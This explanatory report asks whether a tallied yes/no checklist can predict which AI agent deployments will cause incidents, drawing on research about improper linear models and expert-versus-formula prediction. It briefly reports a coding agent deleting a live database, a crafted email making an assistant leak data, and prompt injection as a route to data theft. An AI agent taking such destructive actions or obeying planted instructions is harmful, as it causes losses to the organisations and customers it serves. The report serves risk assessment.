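# Can a simple tallied checklist predict which AI agent deployments will fail?

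## Agent deployments, incidents and tallied checklists

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending mail, changing files or moving money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Companies use agents to write code, serve customers and run office workflows, and many review an agent before it starts real work. The review often consists mainly of yes/no questions, such as whether the agent can see private data, whether a person approves its actions, and whether anyone has tested it on the job it will do. A reviewer could add up the answers, counting one point for each risk factor, and treat a high total as a warning of trouble. Some organisations already apply count rules of this kind to agents. It is much less clear whether the total predicts trouble as well as an experienced reviewer or a statistical model would, and the answer depends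 heavily on how one defines trouble and measures the accuracy of predictions.

### Agents and deployments

No definition of an agent is universally accepted, according to the French data protection authority, CNIL, whose *Agentic AI* (2026) points to around ten competing definitions in a single OECD report. An OECD article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach a goal. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds that agents usually plan and act over several steps. The ability to act matters most for this report because an agent's mistake can cause damage directly, while a chatbot's usually does so only when somebody relies on it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time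 Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases its case for monitoring on this difference.

How much damage an agent can do depends more on how an organisation sets it up than on its name or maker. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. Two coding agents could run on the same model, yet one can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open any of them, while the other browses the web, writes code and releases new features on its own.

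The unit to score is therefore a *deployment*, meaning one agent put to one use in one organisation, with given tools, permissions and oversight. Deciding where one deployment ends and another begins takes some judgement. IMDA describes an agent that Dayos, a software company, uses for internal IT requests. The agent resets passwords without an engineer, proposes repairs for failed connections but needs an engineer to approve them, and does not handle security changes. The password work and the repair work differ enough in oversight to count as two deployments, even though staff would probably speak of one agent.

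### What counts as an incident

From here on, an *incident* is an event in which a deployed agent causes actual harm or loss to someone. This follows the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The paper counts an organisation's financial and reputational losses as harm to property, so a batch of refunds paid to the wrong people is an incident.

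Perset and Aranda class an event that could have led to harm as a hazard, not an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), written for a public archive of reported AI harms, includes "near harm" in its definition of an incident. An event counts as near harm if something outside the system stopped the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this definition, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked. A company can therefore count different numbers of incidents for the same year of operation, depending on which definition it adopts.

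*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases that show how an incident differs from a demonstrated weakness. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database, which is an incident. In the other, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. This is so far only a demonstrated weakness, because no customer came to documented harm.

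Two other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with incidents. An agent that stops halfway through a booking has failed its task, but if a clerk finishes the job, nobody loses more than a few minutes. A company may also cancel an agent project that has harmed no one because it costs too much or saves too little.

A score that predicts one of these outcomes may not predict another, and may even predict its opposite. An agent with no permission to change anything is unlikely to delete a database, but it may be so useless that its owner drops it within months. An agent with broad permissions might finish more of its tasks and also cause more incidents. Demonstrated weaknesses depend partly on where researchers choose to look, so a checklist that predicts them may not predict incidents. A prediction also needs a time period, such as whether an agent will have an incident within a year.

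### Lists that remind and lists that predict

Some checklists remind people to do things, and others forecast outcomes. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) studied the first kind. Eight hospitals in eight cities introduced a 19-item list intended to improve communication and consistency in the operating theatre. Deaths fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8% among 3,955 afterwards, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else improved in the meantime, and hospitals in Ontario later saw no significant fall in deaths or complications when they adopted surgical checklists. Both studies tested whether patients did better once staff used a list, not whether the list could forecast which patients would die.

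Degani and Wiener (1991), in *Human factors of flight-deck checklists*, noted that accident findings often cite a crew's misuse or neglect of the checklist as a probable or contributing cause. Adding up the ticks on such a list would make no sense. Scriven (2000), in *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, observed that almost every item on a preflight list is a necessary condition for safe flight, so a crew that has completed all but one has a reason to stay on the ground.

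The other sort of checklist produces a number that people use to predict an outcome. A hospital example is the qSOFA score, a quick bedside check for patients who may have a dangerous infection. *Comparative Prognostic Performance of qSOFA and SOFA in Emergency Department Patients* lists its three items: at least 22 breaths a minute, systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. Each scores one point, and a total of two or more marks the patient as at raised risk of death. Checklists for agents can use the same vocabulary. An *item* is one question, scored 1 if the risk factor is present and 0 if not. The *tally* is the number of items scored 1. The *threshold* is the tally at or above which a reviewer flags the deployment. The question here concerns only this second sort of checklist, though an organisation could use one list for both purposes.

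Scriven held scored lists to stricter requirements than reminder lists. A scored list should be complete, since a candidate can do well on every listed point and still be poor because of a missing one. Its items should not overlap, or the same fact counts twice. He also distinguished criteria from indicators. Accurate timekeeping is part of what makes a watch good, while people only take a famous brand name as a sign of a good watch. The items in an incident tally are indicators, because access to private data is not itself a leak. Scriven warned that people become ingenious at faking indicators once something important depends on them. This might happen with agents too, since a team that wants approval can name a responsible person who never opens the logs.

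### The refund agent

The example used throughout is a retailer that wants an agent to read customers' emails, decide whether each complaint deserves a refund, and pay the refunds it approves. The reviewer's checklist has eight items.

| Item | When the refund agent scores 1 |
|---|---|
| Acts without approval of each action | Refunds go out before any employee confirms them |
| Can change or delete live data | It can edit order and customer records |
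| Reads content written by outsiders | Always: customers write the emails |
| Can see private data | Always: it looks up names and order histories |
| Can send data or money out | Always: it pays refunds |
| Has no tested way to undo its actions | Nobody has tried to stop or recover a mistaken refund |
| Has no named person watching it | No particular employee checks its activity |
| Nobody has tested it on its real tasks | The retailer never ran it on past complaints |

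Three of the points come from the task itself, so no version of this agent can score below three. The other five depend on the retailer. The tally stays at three if an employee approves every refund, the agent can only read the order records, payments wait a day in a queue from which staff have practised removing them, a named manager checks the log, and the agent has been through a trial on last year's complaints. A retailer that does none of this gets a tally of eight. With a threshold of five, for example, the reviewer would pass the first deployment and flag the second.

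Most of the items have support in existing guidance. IMDA lists sensitive data, access to external systems, write access, reversibility and autonomy among its risk factors, and separately recommends testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages among irreversible actions. But these are expert opinions about what should matter, and neither document is meant to show that deployments with more of these features later have more incidents.

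IMDA also sorts its factors by whether they make a failure worse or more likely, and the eight items include both kinds. Private data, write access and irreversible actions appear under severity, and autonomy appears under likelihood. Access to external systems appears under both, since an agent can leak data outward and can also take in *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. Reversibility affects whether an incident occurs as well as its size, because an incident requires a loss, and a mistaken refund that staff cancel within the day doesn't cause one. This partly justifies using factors that mainly affect severity to predict whether an incident will happen.

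The list is incomplete by Scriven's standard. It omits several of IMDA's factors: how much error the business can tolerate, how complex the task is, whether an outside vendor runs the agent, and whether several agents interact. Some of its items probably overlap too, since approving each refund is one way of watching the agent.

### Measuring a prediction

In a hypothetical example, reviewers score 1,000 deployments of many kinds and then wait a year. The tally had flagged 30 of the 50 deployments that had an incident and 190 of the 950 that did not.

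| | Incident within the year | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of all deployments that have an incident in the period, is 50/1,000, or 5%. *Precision*, the share of flagged deployments that have one, is 30/220, or about 14%, so about six in seven flags are false alarms. The tally is still informative, because only 20 of the 780 unflagged deployments (2.6%) have an incident, which makes flagged deployments roughly five times as likely to have one.

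Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, would be badly misleading here. The tally classifies 790 deployments correctly, but a reviewer who approved every deployment would classify 950 correctly without catching any failures.

*Discrimination* is the ability to rank failing cases above sound ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. We can calculate the AUC from the table using only whether the tally flagged each deployment. The tally flags 60% of failing deployments and leaves 80% of sound ones unflagged, so the failing case scores higher with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The two tie with probability (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.44. Adding half of that gives an AUC of 0.48 +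 0.22 = 0.70. The full count from 0 to 8 could give a somewhat different figure, since it also ranks deployments within the flagged and unflagged groups.

Precision depends on the base rate, even when discrimination stays the same. With the same 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity, if only 10 deployments in 1,000 fail, the tally flags 6 of those and 198 sound ones, for a precision of 3%. If 200 fail, precision rises to 43%. The same checklist can therefore look useless at a cautious bank where few deployments fail, but fairly good at a reckless start-up where many do.

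*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed rates. A raw tally doesn't predict a rate, so to turn a score of six points into a probability, a reviewer has to look up how often deployments with that score had incidents. If the reviewer then quotes 10% for such deployments and about one in ten has an incident, the score is calibrated at that level. A forecast can have calibration without discrimination, or discrimination without calibration. Quoting 5% for every one of the 1,000 deployments would match the overall rate exactly but wouldn't rank them. Doubling every probability in a good forecast would ruin its calibration without changing the ranking.

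The results for qSOFA suggest that the invented numbers are fair to a short tally. *Utility of quick sepsis-related organ failure assessment (qSOFA) to predict outcome* covers 527 patients with pneumonia. The share who died in hospital rose with the score: 10.5% at zero, 11.6% at one, 20.0% at two, and 6 of the 11 patients at three. The base rate was 13.3% and precision at the threshold of two was 24.4%, but the AUC was only 0.58, because most of the patients who died had scored zero or one. A review of many such studies, *qSOFA is a Poor Predictor of Short-Term Mortality in All Patients*, gives a median AUC of 0.68 for deaths in hospital, with individual studies ranging from 0.55 to 0.82. In the median study, qSOFA flagged 52% of the patients who died and 19% of those who lived, with a precision of 20%. Definitions of "altered mental state" also differed between studies, and companies may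 likewise differ on what counts as "has a named person watching it".

### What "as well as" could mean

Expert reviewers and fitted models are the two alternatives to a tally. *Expert reviewers* study the deployment and form an overall judgement. They may have the same eight facts, but they can weigh them as they like. A *fitted model* is a formula with weights estimated from past deployments whose outcomes are known. For example, access to private data might count three times as much as a missing test. A *complex model* is a fitted model with many inputs and interactions between them. Boosted decision trees, a common type, add up many small yes/no trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

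Saying that a tally does as well as one of these rivals could mean that it ranks deployments by risk equally well. That is enough for a security team with time to examine only the riskiest hundred, and AUC is a reasonable measure of ranking. An insurer setting a premium also needs to know whether the risk is 2% or 10%, so a tally that ranks deployments very well but isn't calibrated would be little help.

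Most organisations care most about the decisions, so a comparison between the tally and an expert should give both the same number of flags. If an expert also flagged 220 of the 1,000 deployments but caught 36 failures to the tally's 30, the expert would have done better at that workload, whatever the two AUCs were. Whether the six extra catches justify the expert's fee depends on costs, and so does whether the tally is worth using at all. Suppose each flag triggers a deeper review, which always prevents the incident if one was coming. The retailer and its peers then pay for 220 reviews to prevent 30 incidents, which is worthwhile only if the average incident costs more than about seven reviews. If the review works half the time, the average incident must cost more than about fifteen.

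## Why equally weighted items can predict well

A tally gives a missing test as much weight as permission to delete live data, although one almost certainly matters more for incidents. In the 1970s, psychologists studying student selection and patient diagnosis found that equal weighting often reduces accuracy only slightly, and sometimes predicts better than weights estimated from past cases. The reasons are mostly mathematical, and they depend on conditions that a list of agent risks may not meet.

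A *linear model* predicts an outcome by multiplying each item by a weight and adding up the results. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls such a model *proper* when its weights, usually found by regression, make the predictions fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. An *improper* model's weights are chosen another way, such as by intuition, at random, or by treating all items alike. A tally is an improper model in which every weight is one.

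Dawes's simplest example used two items to predict marital happiness: the rate at which a couple made love minus the rate at which they argued. In data on 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often. When Dawes and a colleague repeated this with 27 people who rated their own happiness, the difference correlated .40 with the ratings, while neither rate alone had a statistically significant relationship.

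### Equal weights against regression

Dawes also compared weighting methods across five earlier studies. He measured accuracy by *correlation*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). He first standardised the predictors, giving them all the same average and spread, because adding a test score in the hundreds to a grade average between 3 and 4 makes no sense. The cross-validated figures come from testing the regression weights on cases not used to estimate them. The last column shows the best fit any weights could achieve on the data in hand.

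| Outcome | Data | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 90 students, 10 predictors | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | The same 90 students | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 students, 3 predictors | .48 | .38 | .54 |
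| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 3 visual features | .97 | None given | .97 |

The grade data appear twice, once for each group of judges, because Dawes was mainly interested in how human judges compared with these models. They count as only one comparison of weights, so equal weights beat cross-validated regression on two data sets and lost on one. The wins are also less certain than they look, because Dawes estimated the weights for faculty ratings on half the sample, about 55 students, and with so few people chance alone could produce the gap between .48 and .38.

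Regression predicted clearly better than equal weights where data were plentiful. The psychiatric study had 78 patients for each predictor, and the fitted weights lost no accuracy on new cases. The grade study had only nine students per predictor, and the correlation fell from .69 to .57 on new cases. Part of the fitted weights' apparent advantage came from chance patterns in the sample, which equal weights cannot pick up because they are not estimated from the data.

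### How weak items combine

A footnote in Dawes's paper contains a formula for how well an equally weighted sum predicts. Suppose a list has M standardised items. The covariance of their sum with the standardised outcome is just the sum of the items' own correlations with it. The variance of the sum is M, one for each item, plus the correlations between all M(M − 1) ordered pairs of items. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives

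correlation of tally with outcome = (sum of item correlations) / √(M + M(M − 1) × mean correlation between items)

Suppose that each of the eight items on the refund agent's list correlates .15 with incidents and .10 with every other item. The numerator is 8 × .15 = 1.2 and the denominator is √(8 + 56 × .10) = 3.69, so the tally correlates about .33 with incidents, more than twice as strongly as any single item.

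Overlap between items reduces the gain. If the items correlate .40 with one another, the denominator grows to 5.51 and the tally's correlation drops to about .22. Adding more items would barely help, because even an endless list could only reach .24, compared with .47 for items that correlate .10.

Items that point the wrong way do more damage. Suppose two of the eight correlate −.15 with incidents, while all eight still correlate .10 with one another. The two bad items cancel two good ones, the numerator falls to .6, and the tally's correlation falls to about .16. Dropping both would raise it to .30, so a reviewer who seriously doubts an item's direction is better off leaving it out.

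### Yes/no items and rare incidents

The formula is for standardised items, but a tally adds raw ones and zeros, which gives the items hidden weights. An item that half of deployments score on has a standard deviation of .50, while one that only 5% score on has a standard deviation of .22, so the rare item does less than half as much to spread deployments out. An item that every deployment scores on adds one point to every total, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. "Reads content written by outsiders" may be such an item if the list covers only customer-service agents. The formula is still exact for a raw tally if all the items are equally common.

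Rare outcomes also keep correlations low. At a base rate of 5%, a risk factor present in half of deployments can correlate at most .23 with incidents, even if every incident occurs in a deployment that has it. At a base rate of 1%, the maximum is .10. The .15 in the worked example is therefore a generous assumption. At a 5% base rate, it means 8.3% of deployments with the risk factor have an incident, compared with 1.7% of those without it, nearly a fivefold difference.

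A tally can rank deployments usefully even if its correlation with failure is low. If 5% of deployments fail, and tallies follow bell-shaped curves of equal width among failing and sound deployments, then correlations of .33, .22 and .16 correspond to AUCs of roughly .87, .77 and .70. Weaker items, which only double the risk from 3.3% to 6.7%, each correlate about .08 with incidents. Eight of them, correlating .10 with one another, give a tally with a correlation of .17 and an AUC of about .71. That AUC seems more realistic for a short list of agent risks, and it is close to the median result for qSOFA.

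### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose one analyst scores deployments by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are standardised items. The analysts disagree about which item matters more, but if X and Y are uncorrelated, their scores correlate .80, so they would put most deployments in a similar order. In general, if X and Y correlate r, the scores correlate (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). This is .93 when r is .5, so the disagreement hardly matters, but only .50 when r is −.5.

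The same is true of longer lists. If eight items have ideal weights of 1 through 8 and every pair of items correlates .10, a plain tally correlates .94 with the ideal score. Multiplying that figure by the ideal score's correlation with incidents gives the tally's correlation with incidents. If the ideal score correlates .35 with incidents, the tally correlates .33. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for this because accuracy changes very little around the best set of weights.

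Even random weights predict fairly well. Dawes (1972) had already argued that they were surprisingly strong in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, and the 1979 paper reports results for 10,000 random sets of weights per study, with every sign fixed in the sensible direction. These models had an average correlation of .51 with student grades, compared with .60 for equal weights. Equal weights must beat the average random model because using them amounts to averaging all the random models together.

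Samuel Wilks had proved a more general result in 1938. As Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, summarised it, with enough predictors virtually any weighting gives the same prediction, provided that all of them point the right way and correlate positively with one another. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) worked out how bad equal weights could be with a limited number of items. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives their formula for the lowest possible squared correlation between the tally and the ideal score:

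minimum r² = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Here k is the number of items and ρ is the correlation between each pair. The minimum occurs when one item should get all the weight and the others none. For eight items, the minimum correlation is .46 if the items correlate .10 with one another, and .69 if they correlate .40. Overlap between items thus makes the choice of weights less important, but it also makes the whole list less informative.

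Wainer's own theorem concerns the average case. He took k unrelated, standardised predictors whose true weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between .25 and .75, and replaced every weight with .5. The expected loss is k/48 of the outcome's variance, or 4.2% for two predictors. Wainer concluded that it was less than k/96, or 2.1% for two predictors, because his proof omits the probability density of the weights. McClelland repeated Wainer's figure.

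The theorem also cannot apply to a typical list of eight unrelated items, because weights that large would on average explain over 200% of the variance. A more sensible range for agent risks might be .05 to .15. With that range, the same calculation gives an expected loss of 0.7% of the total variance, out of the roughly 8.7% that the ideal weights could explain. Equal weights would keep more than nine-tenths of that 8.7%, so Wainer's conclusion largely holds despite the error.

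### How much data fitted weights need

These results explain why a tally might predict almost as well as the ideal weights. It beats a fitted model when ignoring the real differences between items adds less error than estimating them badly. Dawes put the break-even point at about 15 to 20 cases per predictor, which for eight items means 120 to 160 deployments.

Dawes's rule comes from regression on outcomes such as grades, where every case has a value on a scale. Incidents are much less informative. At a 5% base rate, a set of 120 deployments includes only six incidents, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. Fitting the model with 15 to 20 incidents per item would take 2,400 to 3,200 deployments. Few organisations run that many agents, and companies could pool their records only if they scored the same items in the same way.

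Financial portfolios are a more extreme case. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes research by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal on dividing money equally between assets instead of calculating the optimal shares. They estimated that an investor choosing among 50 assets would need 500 years of data before the calculated shares reliably did better. Equal weighting has a smaller advantage in election forecasting. A blog post that shares Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, quotes a study that reworked nine established models for forecasting US elections. Weighting each model's predictors equally cut its error by 4% on average over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012.

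Researchers disagreed about whether equal weights are usually good enough. Wainer thought unequal weights would seldom be worth using even if they were known perfectly, while Einhorn and Hogarth preferred regression when a sample was large enough to show that the weights really differ. Pruzek and Frederick replied to Wainer in 1978 that equal weights help only in very limited situations. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, reached a similar view from simulations in which equal weights beat regression only when the true weights were all positive and fairly similar and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases. Newman still recommended equal weights as the baseline that any more sophisticated model should beat.

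Newman's preferred alternative was ridge regression, a method that shrinks unstable weights to make them less extreme. Darlington's analysis of 1978 shows how much shrinkage a single predictor needs. de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, give his formula, in which r is the true correlation and n is the number of cases:

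best multiplier for the fitted weight = 1 / (1 + ((1 − r²)/r²)/(n − 3))

For an item with a true correlation of .15, this comes to .52 with 50 deployments and .96 with 1,000. An analyst with 50 deployments should therefore cut the fitted weight roughly in half, while one with 1,000 can use it almost unchanged.

Modern methods usually shrink weights towards zero. De Rooij and colleagues instead shrank them towards equality, so that the model starts as a tally and departs from it only where the data support unequal weights. They predicted depression scores from nine scales of a questionnaire about coping with emotions. Their method had a cross-validated squared error of 88.45, against 92.16 for the standard one. The resulting model gave far more weight to catastrophising, the habit of dwelling on how terrible an experience was, than to most of the other scales, so it was no longer a tally.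 This method may suit agent records better than either extreme, since a company could begin with a tally and adjust the weights as incidents accumulate.

### The argument and its five conditions

The case for using a tally to predict agent incidents rests on five conditions:

1. *Known direction*: for every item, scoring 1 really does mean a higher risk of an incident.
2. *Additivity*: the risk from several factors together is close to the sum of their separate effects.
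3. *No strong conflict between items*: deployments that score on some items do not systematically avoid scoring on others.
4. *Consistent scoring*: different reviewers would give the same deployment the same answers.
5. *Too few incidents to estimate weights*: the available records cannot show reliably how much more one item matters than another.

A tally should rank deployments nearly as well as the best possible weights if we know whether each item raises or lowers the risk of failure, the items' effects add up, the items do not conflict, and reviewers score consistently. If there are also too few incidents to estimate those weights, a fitted model is unlikely to do much better than the tally and may well do worse. Each of these conditions is open to a serious objection.

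Harford notes that much of the expertise in a simple model lies in the choice of variables, but an item that describes a real danger can still be associated with fewer incidents in the records. Companies probably watch their most dangerous agents most closely. If so, deployments with no named person watching them may have fewer incidents than average, because companies left only the harmless ones unwatched. The same could happen with testing. In the worked example, two such reversals among eight items halved the tally's correlation. Dawes also wanted each predictor to point the same way whatever the values of the others, which is stricter than requiring the correct direction on average.

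A simple sum can miss harms that require a particular combination of features. An attacker who wants to steal data through a malicious email needs an agent that reads outside content, sees private data and can send something out. An agent with three other items checked gets the same score without posing that danger. But a simple sum can still predict well when features interact. In the ellipse study, each value depended entirely on products of pairs of features, yet an equally weighted sum of the features correlated .97 with that value, because more of any feature always raised it.

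Leaving out interactions can even help when a model moves to a new setting. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple case in which the linear part of the relationship stays the same. Suppose a flexible model trained at one company adds four points of risk, beyond the separate effects, when two risk factors occur together. If the true extra at another company is one point, the flexible model is wrong by three points and the linear model by one. If the true extra is three points, the flexible model does better. The linear model does better whenever less than half of the learned interaction carries over, and errors in estimating the interaction can raise that cut-off. The proof covers numerical outcomes and average squared error. Lin and colleagues say that rare, severe failures need a separate analysis, and agent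 incidents are often rare and severe.

McClelland objected to the assumption that items don't conflict. When people choose between options that are each best in some respect, an option that is better on one attribute is usually worse on another. His example was the Denver police, who had to choose new handgun ammunition in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree how to weigh the ability to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury, so researchers weighted the criteria equally, and the city council accepted the resulting bullet. Dawes presented this as a success for equal weights. McClelland calculated that stopping power and low injury risk correlated −.98 across bullets, and that if stopping power deserved 70% of the weight, equal weights would select a bullet with only about 65% of the best one's value.

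Equal weights work better when a reviewer ranks all proposed deployments, since some proposals will be risky in almost every respect and others in almost none. But if reviewers reject the worst proposals, the agents that go live will more often combine broad permissions with strong safeguards, and their checklist items may conflict even if those of the original proposals did not. The weights then matter more among the approved deployments, which are the only ones whose incidents a company can observe.

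Reviewers will not score perfectly consistently either, because an item such as "has no tested way to undo its actions" leaves room for judgement. Random disagreement does surprisingly little harm, because independent errors partly cancel in the sum. If two reviewers' answers to each item correlate only .5, the tally in the worked example still correlates about .26 with incidents, down from .33. Shared errors do not cancel, so if one company's staff answer every question generously to get their projects approved, all of its tallies will be too low and comparisons with other companies will be misleading.

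The shortage of incidents weakens the case for a fitted model, but it also makes the tally hard to check. A company with six incidents has too few to estimate weights for eight items or to confirm whether each item raises or lowers risk, so it has to rely on expert opinion for both the items and their signs. It also cannot calibrate the tally, because six incidents are too few to give a reliable incident rate for each score.

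## Tallies compared with expert reviewers

A company with few incidents on record needs experts to choose its checklist items and decide which answers count as risky. Those experts could instead read the answers and predict whether a deployment will fail themselves, without a tally. Psychologists have compared these two approaches since the 1950s, mostly on students, patients and job applicants, and formulas have usually predicted at least as well as people. Experts have fared much better in studies that compared decision rules with practising doctors.

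### Choosing information and combining it

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, reviewed the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Researchers call a prediction *clinical* if a person weighs the facts in their head, and *mechanical* if it comes from a rule that treats every case the same way. Tallies and fitted models are both mechanical. Meehl found that mechanical predictions were generally better. Twenty-five years later, Dawes found no study in which judgement had beaten a formula when both used the same codable facts.

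Dawes thought that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. A chess grandmaster, for example, considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones deserve attention. Combining facts is hard partly because they come in different units. Few admissions officers could say whether a grade average of 3.7 with a test score of 680 is better than 3.3 with 750, since that depends on how widely each measure varies and how well it predicts success. Someone reviewing an AI agent has the same difficulty deciding whether the lack of a trial matters more than write access to customer records.

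Dawes's best illustration is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients eventually died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they lived. A regression on the coded features did predict survival. The doctors had evidently noticed the relevant signs but lost information when they combined them into an overall rating. The comparison slightly favored the regression, which was fitted to survival times, while the doctors were rating severity.

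Human judges also did poorly in the studies that Dawes used to compare weighting methods. The figures below are correlations with the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
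| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |

A researcher builds a *model of the judge* by running a regression on the judge's own predictions, then uses the resulting formula in the judge's place. This requires no outcome data, yet the models beat the judges in every row. The usual explanation is that a formula always treats identical cases the same way, which a distracted judge may fail to do. Random weights with sensible signs did about as well as the judges' models or better, so the judges' weights seem to have added little beyond whether each item raises or lowers the prediction. Only five of the 29 psychologists who made the psychiatric predictions, and none of the judges who predicted grades, did better than equal weights.

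These results are weaker evidence about experts than they look. The judges who predicted grades were graduate students, not experienced admissions staff. The .19 for faculty ratings came from a real admissions committee, but the committee's rating scale changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students. With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −.24 to .56, a range that includes the .48 for equal weights. The committee's ratings had also helped decide who got in, so the admitted students would have differed less on those ratings than the applicants did, which would lower the correlation.

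Dawes also discusses a study that is closer to predicting failures. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, compared with 72% for models of their own judgements. Lewis Goldberg later rescaled the ratios because many had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models then beat the officers. Dawes pointed out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better. He chose that ratio after the outcomes were known, which makes it look more accurate than it is. The task was also much easier than finding the 5% of agent deployments that will have an incident, because half of the firms failed.

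### What the meta-analyses found

Larger reviews mostly support Meehl. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (1996) drew on 136 studies and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the two methods across studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and people were in 6% to 16%, with no clear winner in about half.

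*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. With one partial exception, it includes only comparisons in which the experts had at least as much information as the formula. The experts often knew the job and the organisation well, and many had extra information about the applicants.

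| Outcome | Mechanical | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Job advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Student grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

Many of the formulas in this analysis were regressions, which look more accurate on the data used to fit them than they would on new data. The table's figures are partly corrected for this, but under the strictest correction the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes. The last row, a near-tie, includes Dawes's 23 students and the only one of the 25 samples in which experts beat the formula. In that sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement, and the formula's predictions correlated .54.

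Eight of the comparisons used equal weights, as a tally does. The equally weighted score predicted better than the experts in all eight, with an average correlation of .33 against about .23. In one sample of 141 people, the experts also saw results from an ability test that the score left out, and they still did worse. The eight results are not fully independent, since two samples each supplied two of them, and the scores combined ratings and test results instead of yes/no answers. Even so, they are better evidence for tallies than the overall averages, which mix equally weighted scores with fitted models.

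Kuncel and colleagues interpret the gap using the *lens model*, a way of breaking down a judge's accuracy. Judges lose accuracy by giving facts the wrong weights and by changing the weights from case to case. They can gain accuracy by noticing something the formula misses. To measure that gain, researchers correlate the part of the judge's predictions that a formula cannot reproduce with the part of the outcomes that a formula cannot explain. The correlation is usually zero or very small, which suggests that, in these fields at least, the experts' departures from a formula have been mostly noise.

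### Doctors against decision rules

Medicine has hundreds of short scores like qSOFA, and researchers often publish a score's accuracy without asking doctors to predict the same outcomes. Schriger and colleagues (2017) reviewed structured clinical decision aids and found that they were seldom compared with physicians' judgment and seldom superior to it. Without such a comparison, a company that found an AUC of .70 for its agent checklist would know that the tally was better than guessing, but not whether its reviewers could have done as well without it.

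*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors' judgement. In 36 of these, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of the patients who had the disease. The rule missed more in eight comparisons and fewer in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms.

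In nine of the 36 comparisons where the rule and the doctors missed similar numbers of cases, the rule cleared more patients, which would have spared people unnecessary tests. But those nine are about a fifth of all the comparisons, so a hospital that replaced its doctors' judgement with a rule chosen at random from this literature would more likely get equal or worse decisions than better ones. The studies tested rules in place of judgement, so they don't show what happens when a doctor uses a rule as an aid.

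### Why the two sets of studies disagree

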